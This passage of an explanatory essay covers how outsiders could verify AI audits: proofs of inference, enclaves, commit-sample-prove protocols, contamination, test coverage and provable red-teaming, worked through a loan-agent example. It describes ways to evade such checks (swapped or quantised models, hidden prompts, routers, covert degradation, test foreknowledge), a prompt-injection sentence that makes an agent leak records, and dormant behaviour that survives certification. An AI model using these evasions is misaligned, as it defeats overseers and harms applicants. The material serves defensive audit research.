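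Floating-point rounding makes a model's computation hard to repeat exactly, and a mixture-of-experts model may even send the same token to different experts on different runs. *TOPLOC* therefore compares compact fingerprints of the model's activations, which tolerate small numerical differences. In the paper's tests on several types of GPU, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. A provider that knows the method might try subtler changes than those tested.

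Another option is to have two competing servers run the same model. If their answers differ, a protocol by Anchuri and colleagues identifies the correct one in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The protocol requires at least one server to be honest, and Song objects that this does not suit a single company that keeps its model private.

The log also needs protection if the lender controls every machine that writes to it. At a workshop covered in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anjay Friedman of the research organisation RAND discussed how to record inputs and outputs securely and comprehensively for later sampling. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all traffic of a computing cluster, which would provide raw evidence for such checks. It does not address undeclared computers, so a lender could still answer some customers from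 a machine outside the cluster. A customer could catch this by finding that a signed answer they received is missing from the record.

### What counts as the same model

Two files have the same hash only if every bit is the same. This standard can be too strict for judging whether a certificate still applies, because a tiny change to one weight breaks the match even if it never changes an answer. It can also be too loose, because identical weights can behave very differently under different instructions. The borrower needs to know whether the test result is still a good guide to the lender's decisions.

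#### A quantised copy

In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, a provider may audit a quantised copy of a model and deploy the full version. Similarly, a proof could cover a different version of a model from the one that answers users. According to Solberg, the FlashProve team worked from a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had released, and a service might run the model at higher precision.

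An auditor can sometimes use a sample to check whether the copy's result also holds for the full model. Suppose the copy refused 40 of the 10,000 applications, where the limit is 100. The full model also passes if the two versions disagree on at most 60 applications. The auditor runs both versions on 500 applications drawn at random. If the versions disagreed on more than 60 of the 10,000, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the sample would be at most about $0.994^{500}$, or 5%.

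If the copy had refused 95 applications, only five disagreements would be allowed, and the auditor would need a sample of about 4,000 for the same confidence. With a sample that large, the auditor might as well test the full model.

#### Fine-tuning and hidden instructions

A fine-tuned model has different weights, so its provider needs a new certificate or evidence that the change does not matter. The number of weights changed is a poor guide to whether it matters, since a small fine-tune can alter how a model responds to one kind of request. A provider can also change the model's behaviour without modifying the original file.

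Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a real example. Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026 with a system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards. According to the card, if a classifier detected somebody using Fable to develop frontier language models, Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user, by modifying the prompt, steering the activations, or applying a small fine-tune. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the policy, and it now sends such requests to another model, Opus 4.8, with a visible notice.

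All three methods can leave the main weights file unchanged, so its hash would still match. A proof of the whole computation can catch steering or an added fine-tune, because if either changes the answer, the committed weights alone no longer produce it and the provider has no valid proof. An altered prompt is harder to catch because commercial services normally add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the user writes. If the public statement allows any hidden text, the lender can add "refuse applicants from the northern district" and still prove that the tested weights gave the answer.

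Song's commitment therefore includes the hidden prompts, the templates that combine them with the user's text, the number formats and the sampling rule. The prompts remain secret, but the provider cannot change them without changing the published commitment.

#### A router

Many services use a router, a program that decides which of several models should handle a request. Suppose the lender's router sends 1% of applications, chosen at random, to a cheap model that refuses half of them. The cheap model would receive about 100 of the 10,000 test applications and refuse about 50. If the main model refuses 40, the whole system passes with about 90 refusals, even though one applicant in a hundred has a 50% chance of being refused.

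The auditor could require a separate result for every model that the router can choose. The lender would also have to commit to the routing rule. A router that uses the cheap model only when the service is busy might not use it during a test at a quiet hour.

#### Random sampling and rounding

A model that samples its words at random may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. The certificate then describes how often the system refuses, and applies only while the sampling settings stay the same. One common setting, the temperature, controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens. Checking one answer against the weights is not enough if the lender can choose the temperature afterwards.

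Song's sampled checks let the provider alter more of a response without detection. They can miss a change to a single word, and with the default thresholds, the provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass.

Song also measured how much computation a provider could avoid by skipping the parts of a long text that receive almost no attention in the model. For a model with four billion weights and a checker that saw only the outputs of the attention step, the upper bound was 12% to 15% of the computation at 4,000 tokens and 34% to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting changes are no larger than ordinary rounding errors. Song therefore wants providers to publish this upper bound for every committed model.

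### What an agent has to commit to

The lender's agent may look up credit records, remember earlier dealings with a customer, and pass the model's verdict to another program that makes the offer. Changing any of these can change who gets a loan. For the certificate to apply to the agent, the lender would have to commit to at least the following:

- the weights, their number format, and any added fine-tune or steering;
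- the system prompt, the templates, and the software that prepares the application for the model;
- the sampling settings and limits on length or reasoning effort;
- the routing rule, every model it can choose, and any filter that blocks or rewrites answers;
- the tools, including their versions and what the agent may do with them;
- the agent's initial memory and the rule for updating it;
- the program that turns the model's output into an offer or a refusal.

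The lender can hash these parts separately and publish one commitment to the list of hashes. The auditor then has to test the assembled agent, because a score for the model alone would not cover the other parts.

Some parts of the system cannot stay fixed, such as a credit database that changes every day. The lender can commit only to which database the agent consults, and keep a signed record of each result. Song's guarantee does not cover whether outside tools return accurate information. If the database wrongly lists a borrower as bankrupt, the decision can be wrong even when every proof is valid.

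Memory is difficult for a different reason. An auditor who tested the agent with an empty memory has little evidence about how it behaves after a year of dealing with the same customer. Song's design links each turn of a conversation to a commitment to the previous state, which prevents the provider from substituting another history but doesn't show how the agent will behave with that history.

A commitment that covers everything no longer matches once the lender corrects even a spelling mistake in its prompt. A lender that changes its prompt once a month could repeat the loan test each time, which takes FlashProve about a day on one chip. For details that change daily, such as the date or the current interest rate, the auditor could specify a permitted range and test several values within it.

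Forethought wants AI companies to publish "system specs", which would describe how the whole deployed system behaves, not just the model. It also wants them to promise not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only to certain requests. Forethought concedes that such promises offer rather weak protection, and expects third-party verification to follow eventually. A system spec would be a useful starting point for that, because an auditor needs to know which parts the system has before checking that the commitment covers them.

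### When one agent checks another

Suppose the lender runs its agent in an enclave. The borrower's agent could check the certificate as follows before sending any financial records.

1. It fetches the certificate from a public log and checks the signature or proof, the test, the pass condition and the auditor's identity. The borrower has told it which auditors to trust.
2. It checks that the certificate has not expired and that nobody has withdrawn it.
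3. It sends the lender a fresh random number. The lender's enclave returns an attestation containing the number, a public key, and the commitment to the agent now running.
4. If this commitment matches the certificate, the borrower's agent encrypts the application with the public key and sends it.
5. It receives the decision with a signed record, confirms that the record contains the hash of its own application, and stores it for a later challenge.

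The last step matters because the lender could discard the enclave's answer and send its own refusal. Grace Kind includes protection against this among four guarantees that AI services should offer. The service should use the input the customer sent, run the requested model with the requested settings, and return the output the model generated.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the borrower's agent could still compare lenders by their certificates and reject a decision that came without a valid proof, but by then the lender would have the records. Checking would also take more work, though a program could manage it. Answers from 20 lenders would come with about 380 MB of FlashProve proofs, which one processor thread could check in around seven minutes.

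#### Expiry and withdrawal

A certificate can become unreliable even if the tested weights stay the same. The test questions may leak, the auditor may find a bug in the scoring code, or real applicants may come to differ from the invented ones used in the test. The auditor should therefore set an expiry date based on how soon such problems are likely to arise.

Some problems, such as a flaw in the enclave's software, call for immediate withdrawal. Trask and colleagues explain that the signed report is tied to the version of the processor's firmware that is running, so a verifier can refuse anything older than a chosen version. The borrower's agent needs an up-to-date list of these decisions. It should accept a list from the lender only if the auditor has recently signed and dated it. Otherwise, the lender could keep presenting an old list. If the agent cannot get a current list, it is safest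 not to share the financial records.

### What providers offer so far

No large provider of closed models appears to offer customers a link between each answer and an audit result yet. Anthropic has built some of the technology. It committed to prototyping provable inference, a way to show that particular weights produced an output. According to an October 2026 update in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the prototype runs on production inference and checks outputs against a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures caught one rare, harmless error. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it wants strong assurance that nobody has altered its models' output and sees several ways to achieve that.

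This work can protect Anthropic from an intruder or a dishonest employee, but it does not yet help a customer who doubts Anthropic itself. Song makes the general objection that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

FlashProve is more relevant to outsiders. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects it to help evaluators confirm that they are testing the model being served, and customers of routing services check that they got the model they paid for. Progress has been fast. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. But Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress", and it tested FlashProve on a Meta model, not one of its own.

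A commercial enclave service can already help show that the tested model is the one that answers. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. If an auditor tested that exact configuration, customers could connect the result with the service they use, though Bicakci does not mention such an audit.

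The enclave used to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shut down after the test. Trask and colleagues describe no link between the weights it held and the model that Google serves to the public, so a customer has no technical way to tell whether the two are the same.

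## Why the model must be fixed before the test is drawn

Suppose the lender proves that its committed model refused only 40 of the 10,000 test applications, and that the same model decides every real application. The refusal count covers only those 10,000 applications, which don't include the borrower's, so it doesn't by itself show that the model rarely refuses people who meet the criteria.

A sound proof establishes only that the model met the pass condition on this test set, not that it would do so on fresh applications from the same source. Whether the result carries over depends on what the lender knew about the test while it could still change the model. Luck and colleagues found that when a provider knew the test in advance, a model certified as more than 99% accurate could score below 30% on fresh data from the same source.

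### What the auditor checks and what the auditor wants

To keep the two claims apart, Luck and colleagues write $h$ for the model, $S$ for a test set of $n$ cases, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the source from which the auditor draws them. In an accuracy audit, the model has an error rate on the test and a true error rate:

$$\hat\ell_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y], \qquad \ell(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x) \neq y].$$

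The test gives $\hat\ell_S(h)$ exactly, but nobody can do more than estimate $\ell(h)$. If $t$ is the highest true error the auditor wants to allow and $\delta$ is a tolerance for sampling luck, the audit involves three conditions:

- **The empirical condition $f$:** $\hat\ell_S(h) \le t + \delta$. This is the pass condition, which the proof checks.
- **The true property $F$:** $\ell(h) \le t$. This is what the auditor wants to know.
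- **The relaxed property $\tilde F$:** $\ell(h) \le t + 2\delta$. This is what the auditor can learn from a pass.

The relaxed property is needed because no finite test can distinguish a true error of $t$ from one slightly higher. The pass mark is halfway between $t$ and $t+2\delta$, so a model with a true error of $t$ still passes, and one with a true error of $t+2\delta$ still fails, as long as the measured error is off by less than $\delta$.

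### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues' protocol has three steps, and their order is what makes it secure.

1. The provider commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws $n$ fresh cases independently from the source and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model satisfies $f$ on those cases.

Once the provider has committed to a model, that model has a fixed true error rate. Each new case then works like the toss of a biased coin, and ordinary statistics gives the likely gap between the measured error rate and the true one. If the provider chooses the model after seeing the cases, the cases are no longer a random sample for that model, and the calculation does not apply.

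The paper's main theorem covers accuracy and any other property for which a suitable $f$ exists. A model that has the property $F$ passes, except with probability $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$. A provider that passes holds a committed model with the relaxed property $\tilde F$, except with probability about $\kappa + p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$. The provider cannot change its model after committing, and the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has the property.

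The false negative rate $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$ is the chance that a good model fails because the draw includes unusually many cases it gets wrong, which is a risk for honest providers. This rate also has to be negligible for zero knowledge in the strict sense, because a failure reveals something about the model to the auditor. The false positive rate $p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$ is the chance that a model that lacks even $\tilde F$ passes because of a lucky draw. The last term, $\kappa$, comes from the cryptography and is the chance that the verifier accepts a proof from a provider that doesn't hold a model satisfying the statement. In a well-built proof system, $\kappa$ is so small that nearly all the remaining risk comes from the draw, so an auditor who wants more certainty needs a larger test.

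The theorem assumes that the auditor follows the protocol, but the certificate would look the same if one of the consumer organisation's employees had given the lender the applications a week early. The borrower's agent also did not see which step came first, so the certificate should include evidence of the order. For instance, the lender could post its commitment to a public log, and the auditor could then pick the cases from a large private pool, using random numbers that a public source releases after the posting.

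### What a pass means in numbers

For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality limits both $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$ to at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the exponent is $-8$ and the bound is about 0.0007. If the auditor wants a true error of at most 5%, the pass mark is 7%, and the auditor can conclude from a pass that the true error is at most 9%.

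The 0.0007 is the chance that a model with a true error above 9% passes. The chance that a model which has passed is that bad is a different number, because it also depends on which models providers submit. If 999 of every 1,000 submitted models were that bad, up to 0.67 of them would pass on average, alongside the one good model, so as many as 40% of the certificates could belong to bad models.

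Halving the tolerance takes four times as many cases, so a tolerance of one percentage point requires 40,000. At FlashProve's speed, proving 40,000 one-token answers would take a single chip more than four days. With only 500 questions, as in the benchmarks that Schnabl and colleagues ran in their enclave, the tolerance at the same confidence is about nine points.

The loan test allows 100 refusals in 10,000, or 1%. By the same formula, a pass shows only that the true refusal rate is at most 3%. That bound is loose because the formula has to work for any error rate, and results vary much less when the rate is close to zero. A direct calculation supports a stronger conclusion, because if the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of 100 or fewer refusals would be below one in 10,000. But a lender whose true rate is exactly 1% would fail nearly half the time, so an honest lender should aim well below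 the limit. At a true rate of 0.7%, its chance of failing is under 0.4%.

Comparisons between groups need more data, because chance affects the result for each group. Luck and colleagues analyse demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives two groups a favourable answer. The pass mark becomes $t+2\delta$, a pass guarantees only $t+4\delta$, and the error bound is $4e^{-2n_{\min}\delta^2}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants come from the northern district, a tolerance of $\delta = 0.02$ gives a bound of 2.7, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. The auditor would need about 10,000 applications from that district to reduce the bound to 0.0013.

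These figures are for a single attempt. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and published the top scorer. If the lender submitted 27 bad models and the auditor drew a new test for each, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 1.8%, or 49% with 1,000 bad models. The auditor should therefore publish every attempt, including any the lender withdrew from.

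### Nine published protocols

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published protocols for private audits and judged six at least partly vulnerable to a provider that prepares for the test. They stress that the cryptography is not broken. Each proof is valid but covers only one dataset, and an auditor usually wants to know about more than that dataset.

Three of the six protocols measure accuracy. Their designers did not say when the provider first sees the test data, but they suggested public datasets, which a provider can study beforehand. These three are easy to repair because their existing proofs fit into the third step of commit-sample-prove. Two others check fairness on data the provider supplies.

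The sixth certifies that a provider trained its model with differential privacy, a method that limits what the model can reveal about any one person in the training data. Drawing a fresh test does not help, because the property concerns the training and the provider chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records so that the provider could prove where each record came from. They leave an efficient and secure version to future work.

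One of the three protocols that held up, a 2022 design by Daniel Kang and colleagues, already fixed the model before revealing the test. The provider commits to the model, the client commits to the test set, and both put down a deposit before the client reveals the test. A provider that cannot prove the required accuracy loses its deposit, which also discourages it from withdrawing after seeing the questions. The other two protocols rely on real customers' queries after the model is in use. Those queries are always fresh, but one of the two protocols gives no assurance before deployment. All three lack a formal guarantee about cases beyond those they check, though Luck and colleagues think similar analysis could supply one.

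### Using a test more than once

In the zero-knowledge version, the lender sees the applications and can train its next model on them, so each test set can be used for only one audit. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they rely on public test data or reuse data when the provider has already learned a substantial part of it.

The auditor therefore needs a steady supply of new cases from the same source, which can be difficult in practice. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives monthly scores on a mathematics benchmark that regularly replaces its problems. One unchanged model scored 23.1% in December 2025 and 47.8% in January 2026. A second model also had its best month in January, which suggests that the January problems were easier. If the loan test varied as much, a lender could pass or fail depending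 on the month. Drawing every test from one large pool would avoid this, as long as the pool stayed secret.

Another approach needs no fresh test. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* proposes a measure that the provider can calculate from the model and its training data. The provider makes a series of small changes to the weights and records how much the model's error on the training data grows. Models whose error stays stable tend to do better on new data, and in the paper's experiments the measure flagged overfitted models that test accuracy had not revealed. For one image classifier, the zero-knowledge proof took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours to prove the whole training run. But the measure is a proxy for how well a model generalises from its training data, so if the lender's past decisions were unfair to one district, a model that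 had learned to repeat them reliably could still get a good result.

#### What leaks through the results

If the test runs in sealed hardware, as in the Gemini pilot, the lender never sees the applications and the auditor can use them again. The order of steps also matters less, because a model cannot depend on a test the lender knows nothing about. But each published result gives the lender a little information about the test. A lender that fails can adjust its model, try again, and keep whatever changes seem to help.

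Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put a limit on this damage. Suppose the results so far amount to $k$ bits of information, where one pass or fail is one bit. There are at most $2^k$ possible sets of results, so the lender's next model can depend on the test in at most $2^k$ ways. If each of those possible models has a chance of at most $\beta$ of passing undeservedly, the total chance is at most

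$$2^k \beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.0007$, five earlier pass-or-fail results raise the bound to about 2%, and eleven raise it above 1, where it guarantees nothing. An exact count of refusals has 10,001 possible values, so publishing it even once makes the bound useless. These bounds assume the worst case, and few lenders could use the information so efficiently. Still, an auditor that wants to reuse a hidden test should announce only whether the model passed.

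A larger test allows more reuse. With 40,000 applications and the same tolerance of two percentage points, $\beta$ falls to about $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$, and the bound stays below 0.0001 even after 30 results.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a test set that people can query only through a program. If a model's result on its training data is close to its result on the hidden test, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test, as long as the model overfits only a limited number of times. An enclave could run such a program for the loan test, but the lender would have to load its training data as well.

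Reusing a test set also causes problems in practice. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit models to be scored on one hidden test set, and the organisers use a new set for the final ranking. Comparing the two scores frequently shows significant overfitting to the reused set.

#### When the test is in the training data

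Public tests can get into a model's training data by accident. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training dozens of small language models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of a set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions without getting any better at mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million weights, so the number of copies that matters for a commercial model may be quite different.

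The effect can be large in bigger models too. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding benchmark problems to the fine-tuning data of a seven-billion-weight model raised its average score on six benchmarks from 42.5% to 53.3%.

One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI examined and has since dropped. In one task, the automatic check requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved the task and, in its written reasoning, recalled that the parameter first appeared in version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI had considered this task almost impossible, along with 30 others that the model solved.

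Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment suggests a simple check for the loan test. The auditor could rewrite some applications with different names, amounts and wording but the same merits. If the lender's model refuses many more of the new versions than of the originals, it was probably trained on the originals.

### Hidden tests and public ones

Even carefully prepared tests can contain many mistakes. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not consistently solved, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some automatic checks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Scoring programs also need inspection. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used one gave a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%.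 If the test and its scoring program are secret, outsiders cannot find such errors. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane point out in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* that a private benchmark requires trust in its organiser.

#### Private tests that others can spot-check

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform meant to reduce that trust. It runs private benchmarks in five ways, depending on whether the two sides trust the model's owner, the benchmark's owner, a third party, an enclave, or nobody. If they trust nobody, they use secure multi-party computation.

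These options differ greatly in how much time and data they need. For the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an enclave took about 1% longer than an ordinary machine. Secure computation took 12.3 seconds per question, about 230 times as long, and the two sides had to exchange 199 terabytes of data for a test of 5,153 questions. At that speed, the 10,000 loan applications would take about 34 hours. That is much less than the five weeks implied by Allen and colleagues' figure, but TRUCE used two H100 chips with a fast connection between them. The efficient version also assumes that both sides run the protocol faithfully, and a borrower may not want to trust the lender to do so.

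Rajore and colleagues let others judge a hidden test by having its owner publish a separate commitment to every question. A reviewer then picks some questions at random, and the owner opens those commitments. If all 100 questions in a sample are good, the reviewer can conclude that at least 95% of the whole test is good. If fewer were good, the chance of seeing no bad ones would be below $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The later evaluation must use the same commitments, because otherwise the owner could show the reviewer a good test and run a poor one. An enclave can check directly that the commitments match, while other set-ups need a zero-knowledge proof.

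A regulator could check the consumer organisation's loan test in this way without showing it to the lender. The opened questions should then be removed from the test in case they leak. But the method checks each question separately. If all 10,000 applications came from nearly identical people, each could look fine and the test would still be poor. A reviewer who sees 100 of them would probably notice this similarity, but might not notice that the test contains no self-employed applicants. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that their audits may miss problems with a benchmark.

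#### Public problems with hidden answers

In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish the problems and keep the answers secret. A provider submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is correct. Everyone can inspect the problems and verify the results, and one provider's submission does not reveal the solutions to later providers.

This requires problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. P4Bench asks the model to find either true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula or an unknown exponent. For example, the model might have to find an $x$ for which $3^x$ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. One answer is $x = 3$, because $3^3$ is 27, which is three sevens plus 6. With larger numbers, the exponent is much harder to find but still easy to check. In experiments with frontier models, Zhao and colleagues found that the problems could distinguish stronger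 models from weaker ones, and that making and checking the proofs was practical.

The loan test could not work this way, because anyone who reads the lender's published criteria knows that the right answer is always "approve". A provider could keep its own correct answers to P4Bench problems and train its next model on them, so the organisers would still need to publish new problems from time to time.

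A P4Bench proof shows that the provider has a correct answer, but not where the answer came from. This is the biggest gap for an audit of a hidden model, because the provider could have used a conventional solving program or a competitor's model, or had an employee work out the answer. To close the gap, the provider would also have to prove that its committed model produced the answer, and link the two proofs.

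## What the test leaves uncovered

Suppose the lender committed to its model before anyone drew the 10,000 applications, the proof is sound, and the same model decides real applications. The borrower's agent then has good evidence about how often this model refuses people like those in the test. But South and colleagues warn that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and that even well-made benchmarks often miss edge cases. For example, a test may check how a model treats women and how it treats immigrants, but not how it treats immigrant women.

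A test's coverage is the share of situations a model will encounter that the test gives evidence about, and better cryptography does not increase that share.

### Rare failures

Imagine that the auditor also checks the lender's letters for a more serious fault, revealing another customer's financial details, and finds no case of it in 10,000 letters. If the model makes this mistake at a rate $p$, the chance of 10,000 clean letters is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

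$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one bad letter with a probability of more than 95%, so 0.03% is the 95% upper bound. For a clean test of $n$ cases, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At 0.03%, a lender that sends 10,000 letters a day would reveal somebody's details three times a day. A chatbot with the same test result could fail 300 times in a million daily conversations.

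The auditor would need about three million clean letters to reduce the bound to one in a million. At FlashProve's speed, a single chip would take about 11 months to prove them all, even if each were a one-token answer. An enclave would be much faster, but somebody would still have to write three million different cases.

The value of a clean test depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities, that a model fails at a rate $p$ or at half that rate. A clean test of $n$ cases multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

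$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

With 10,000 cases and $p = 0.1\%$, this factor is about 0.007, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. With $p = 0.001\%$ it is 0.95, so the auditor learns almost nothing. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean cases cannot halve the odds if the failure is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur also argues against dismissing benchmarks. If a model causes harm in 1% of cases, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harm. Unjustified refusals are probably common enough for the loan test to measure them well, but leaks of customers' details may be too rare.

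*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast rare failures across up to a thousand times as many queries. It looks at the probability that the model produces the bad behaviour in response to each query. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, and the forecast extends this pattern. An auditor could use the method to estimate the risk in ten million letters from a test of 10,000. The result would be a forecast rather than a bound, and it would apply only to more letters of the same kind.

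### Average cases and worst cases

The bounds so far are average-case guarantees. They limit how often the model fails when inputs come from the same source $\mathcal{D}$ as the test. A worst-case guarantee rules out failure for every input in some set $R$. If $\mathrm{fail}_W(x)$ is 1 when the model with weights $W$ fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, the two guarantees are

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\mathrm{fail}_W(x) = 1] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{fail}_W(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in R.$$

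The difference matters most when somebody chooses the input. Suppose the lender's agent reads web pages to check where an applicant works, and a certain sentence on a page would make it send the applicant's records to a stranger. If one page in a billion contains that sentence by chance, a random test of 10,000 pages has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a page, but a thief who knows the sentence can use it every time.

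The provider itself may also have planted hidden behaviour. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite test can rule out behaviour that stays dormant until certification.

### Situations the test does not contain

A model can also pass the test and wrongly refuse many ordinary people if the test leaves them out. Suppose 5% of real applicants are self-employed but none of the invented ones are. A model that refuses every self-employed applicant and 0.4% of the others would pass the loan test with about 40 refusals. In real use it would refuse 5.4% of the people who meet the criteria. The sampling theorem of Luck and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only the source the auditor samples from.

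Real applications may also be less complete than invented ones. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on 300 pairs of tasks, with all the evidence available and with critical pieces withheld. It separates tasks that an agent handles unsafely even with full evidence from tasks where unsafe behaviour appears only when something is missing. A task counts as free of observed failures only if the agent acts safely under every combination of missing critical pieces. The consumer organisation could likewise withhold payslips and bank statements, because a lender's agent that is careful with a complete file might invent an income when the payslip is missing.

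#### Long tasks

The arithmetic is much less favourable for agents that work through long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to handle a complicated business loan, looking up records, writing to the applicant and using other programs. An auditor who watches ten such loans sees 10,000 steps. But one early mistake can affect everything that follows, so the steps are not 10,000 independent trials. The auditor has seen ten tasks, and if all ten went well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

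$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%.$$

To get back to 0.03%, the auditor would have to watch 10,000 complete loans, or ten million steps. Also, if the agent can choose between ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of just ten steps, and the test will contain very few of those that the agent meets in use.

#### Harms that nobody defined

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that an audit always requires a baseline that someone has set in advance, such as a technical specification, a law or a set of ethical principles. Their system produces zero-knowledge proofs of precise statements about a model, but auditors still have to judge whether those statements amount to compliance with the law.

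The loan test counts only refusals, so a lender could pass by approving everyone, even if it charged people from one district twice the interest. Once somebody notices the problem, the auditor can add interest rates to the pass condition. Until then, the certificate correctly shows that the model passed the test while the lender overcharges those borrowers.

### Proving a red-team exercise

Red-teamers use each of the model's replies to choose their next input, so they can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss. A proof can show each attempt and confirm that the committed model gave the stated reply, but it cannot show whether the search was any good. For example, a team could get a valid proof of 1,000 refusals by politely asking for another customer's records 1,000 times without trying anything else.

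Kaur expresses the value of an unsuccessful search with two probabilities. One, $q_1$, is the chance that the team's procedure breaks an unsafe model. The other, $q_0$, is the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the team fails to break the lender's model, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

In one of Kaur's invented examples, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, so one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. If both probabilities are 0.9, the factor is 1 and the campaign provides no evidence. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which corresponds only to $q_1$ and so cannot distinguish these cases.

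Neither probability appears in the record of the attempts. An auditor could estimate them by giving the same team some models with known flaws and some without, and counting how often the team breaks each kind.

#### What the two sides would have to agree on

If a red-team exercise is to decide whether the lender passes, the lender and the auditor have to fix at least four things before it starts:

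- the budget, including the number of attempts, their length, and whether attackers may restart a conversation;
- the attackers, meaning the people and their skills, or the attack program with its weights, instructions and random numbers, and how much they know about the lender's model;
- the judge that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, with its marking instructions;
- the stopping rule, such as "after 10,000 attempts or the first failure".

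Without a stopping rule, the lender could end the exercise before any failure was found, or the auditor could continue until one was. As with other tests, the lender should commit to its model first, and a missing reply should count as a failure.

If the attacker is a program, a provider could in principle prove the whole exercise. Let $A$ be the attacker model, $f$ the lender's model with weights $W$, and $J$ the judge. For each attempt $t$, the proof would have to show that

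$$a_t = A(h_{t-1}, r_t), \qquad y_t = f(a_t, W), \qquad v_t = J(a_t, y_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier attempts, replies and verdicts, and $r_t$ is a random number that the lender cannot choose. If all three models are as large as Llama 4 Maverick and each processes 2,048 tokens per attempt, 10,000 attempts would take one chip about six and a half days at FlashProve's speed. The lender would also need a copy of the attacker to make the proof, and could use it to train its next model. An enclave would avoid this problem.

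Nobody appears to have published a proof of a complete red-team exercise. South and colleagues mention red-teaming only as something a certificate could include. The closest example is the Gemini pilot, in which an enclave ran hostile prompts through a commercial model. But AVERI used a fixed set of prompts, and its staff graded the replies outside the enclave. Human attackers would be even harder to put into a proof, because nobody can cryptographically commit to a person's ingenuity, although a signed log can record what they typed.

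A successful attack gives much firmer evidence, because a single proof that the committed model revealed a customer's records shows that it can do so, no matter how the team found the input. The lender has little reason to produce such a proof, so the auditor should run the exercise in an enclave or insist on signed replies.

### Proofs over a whole region

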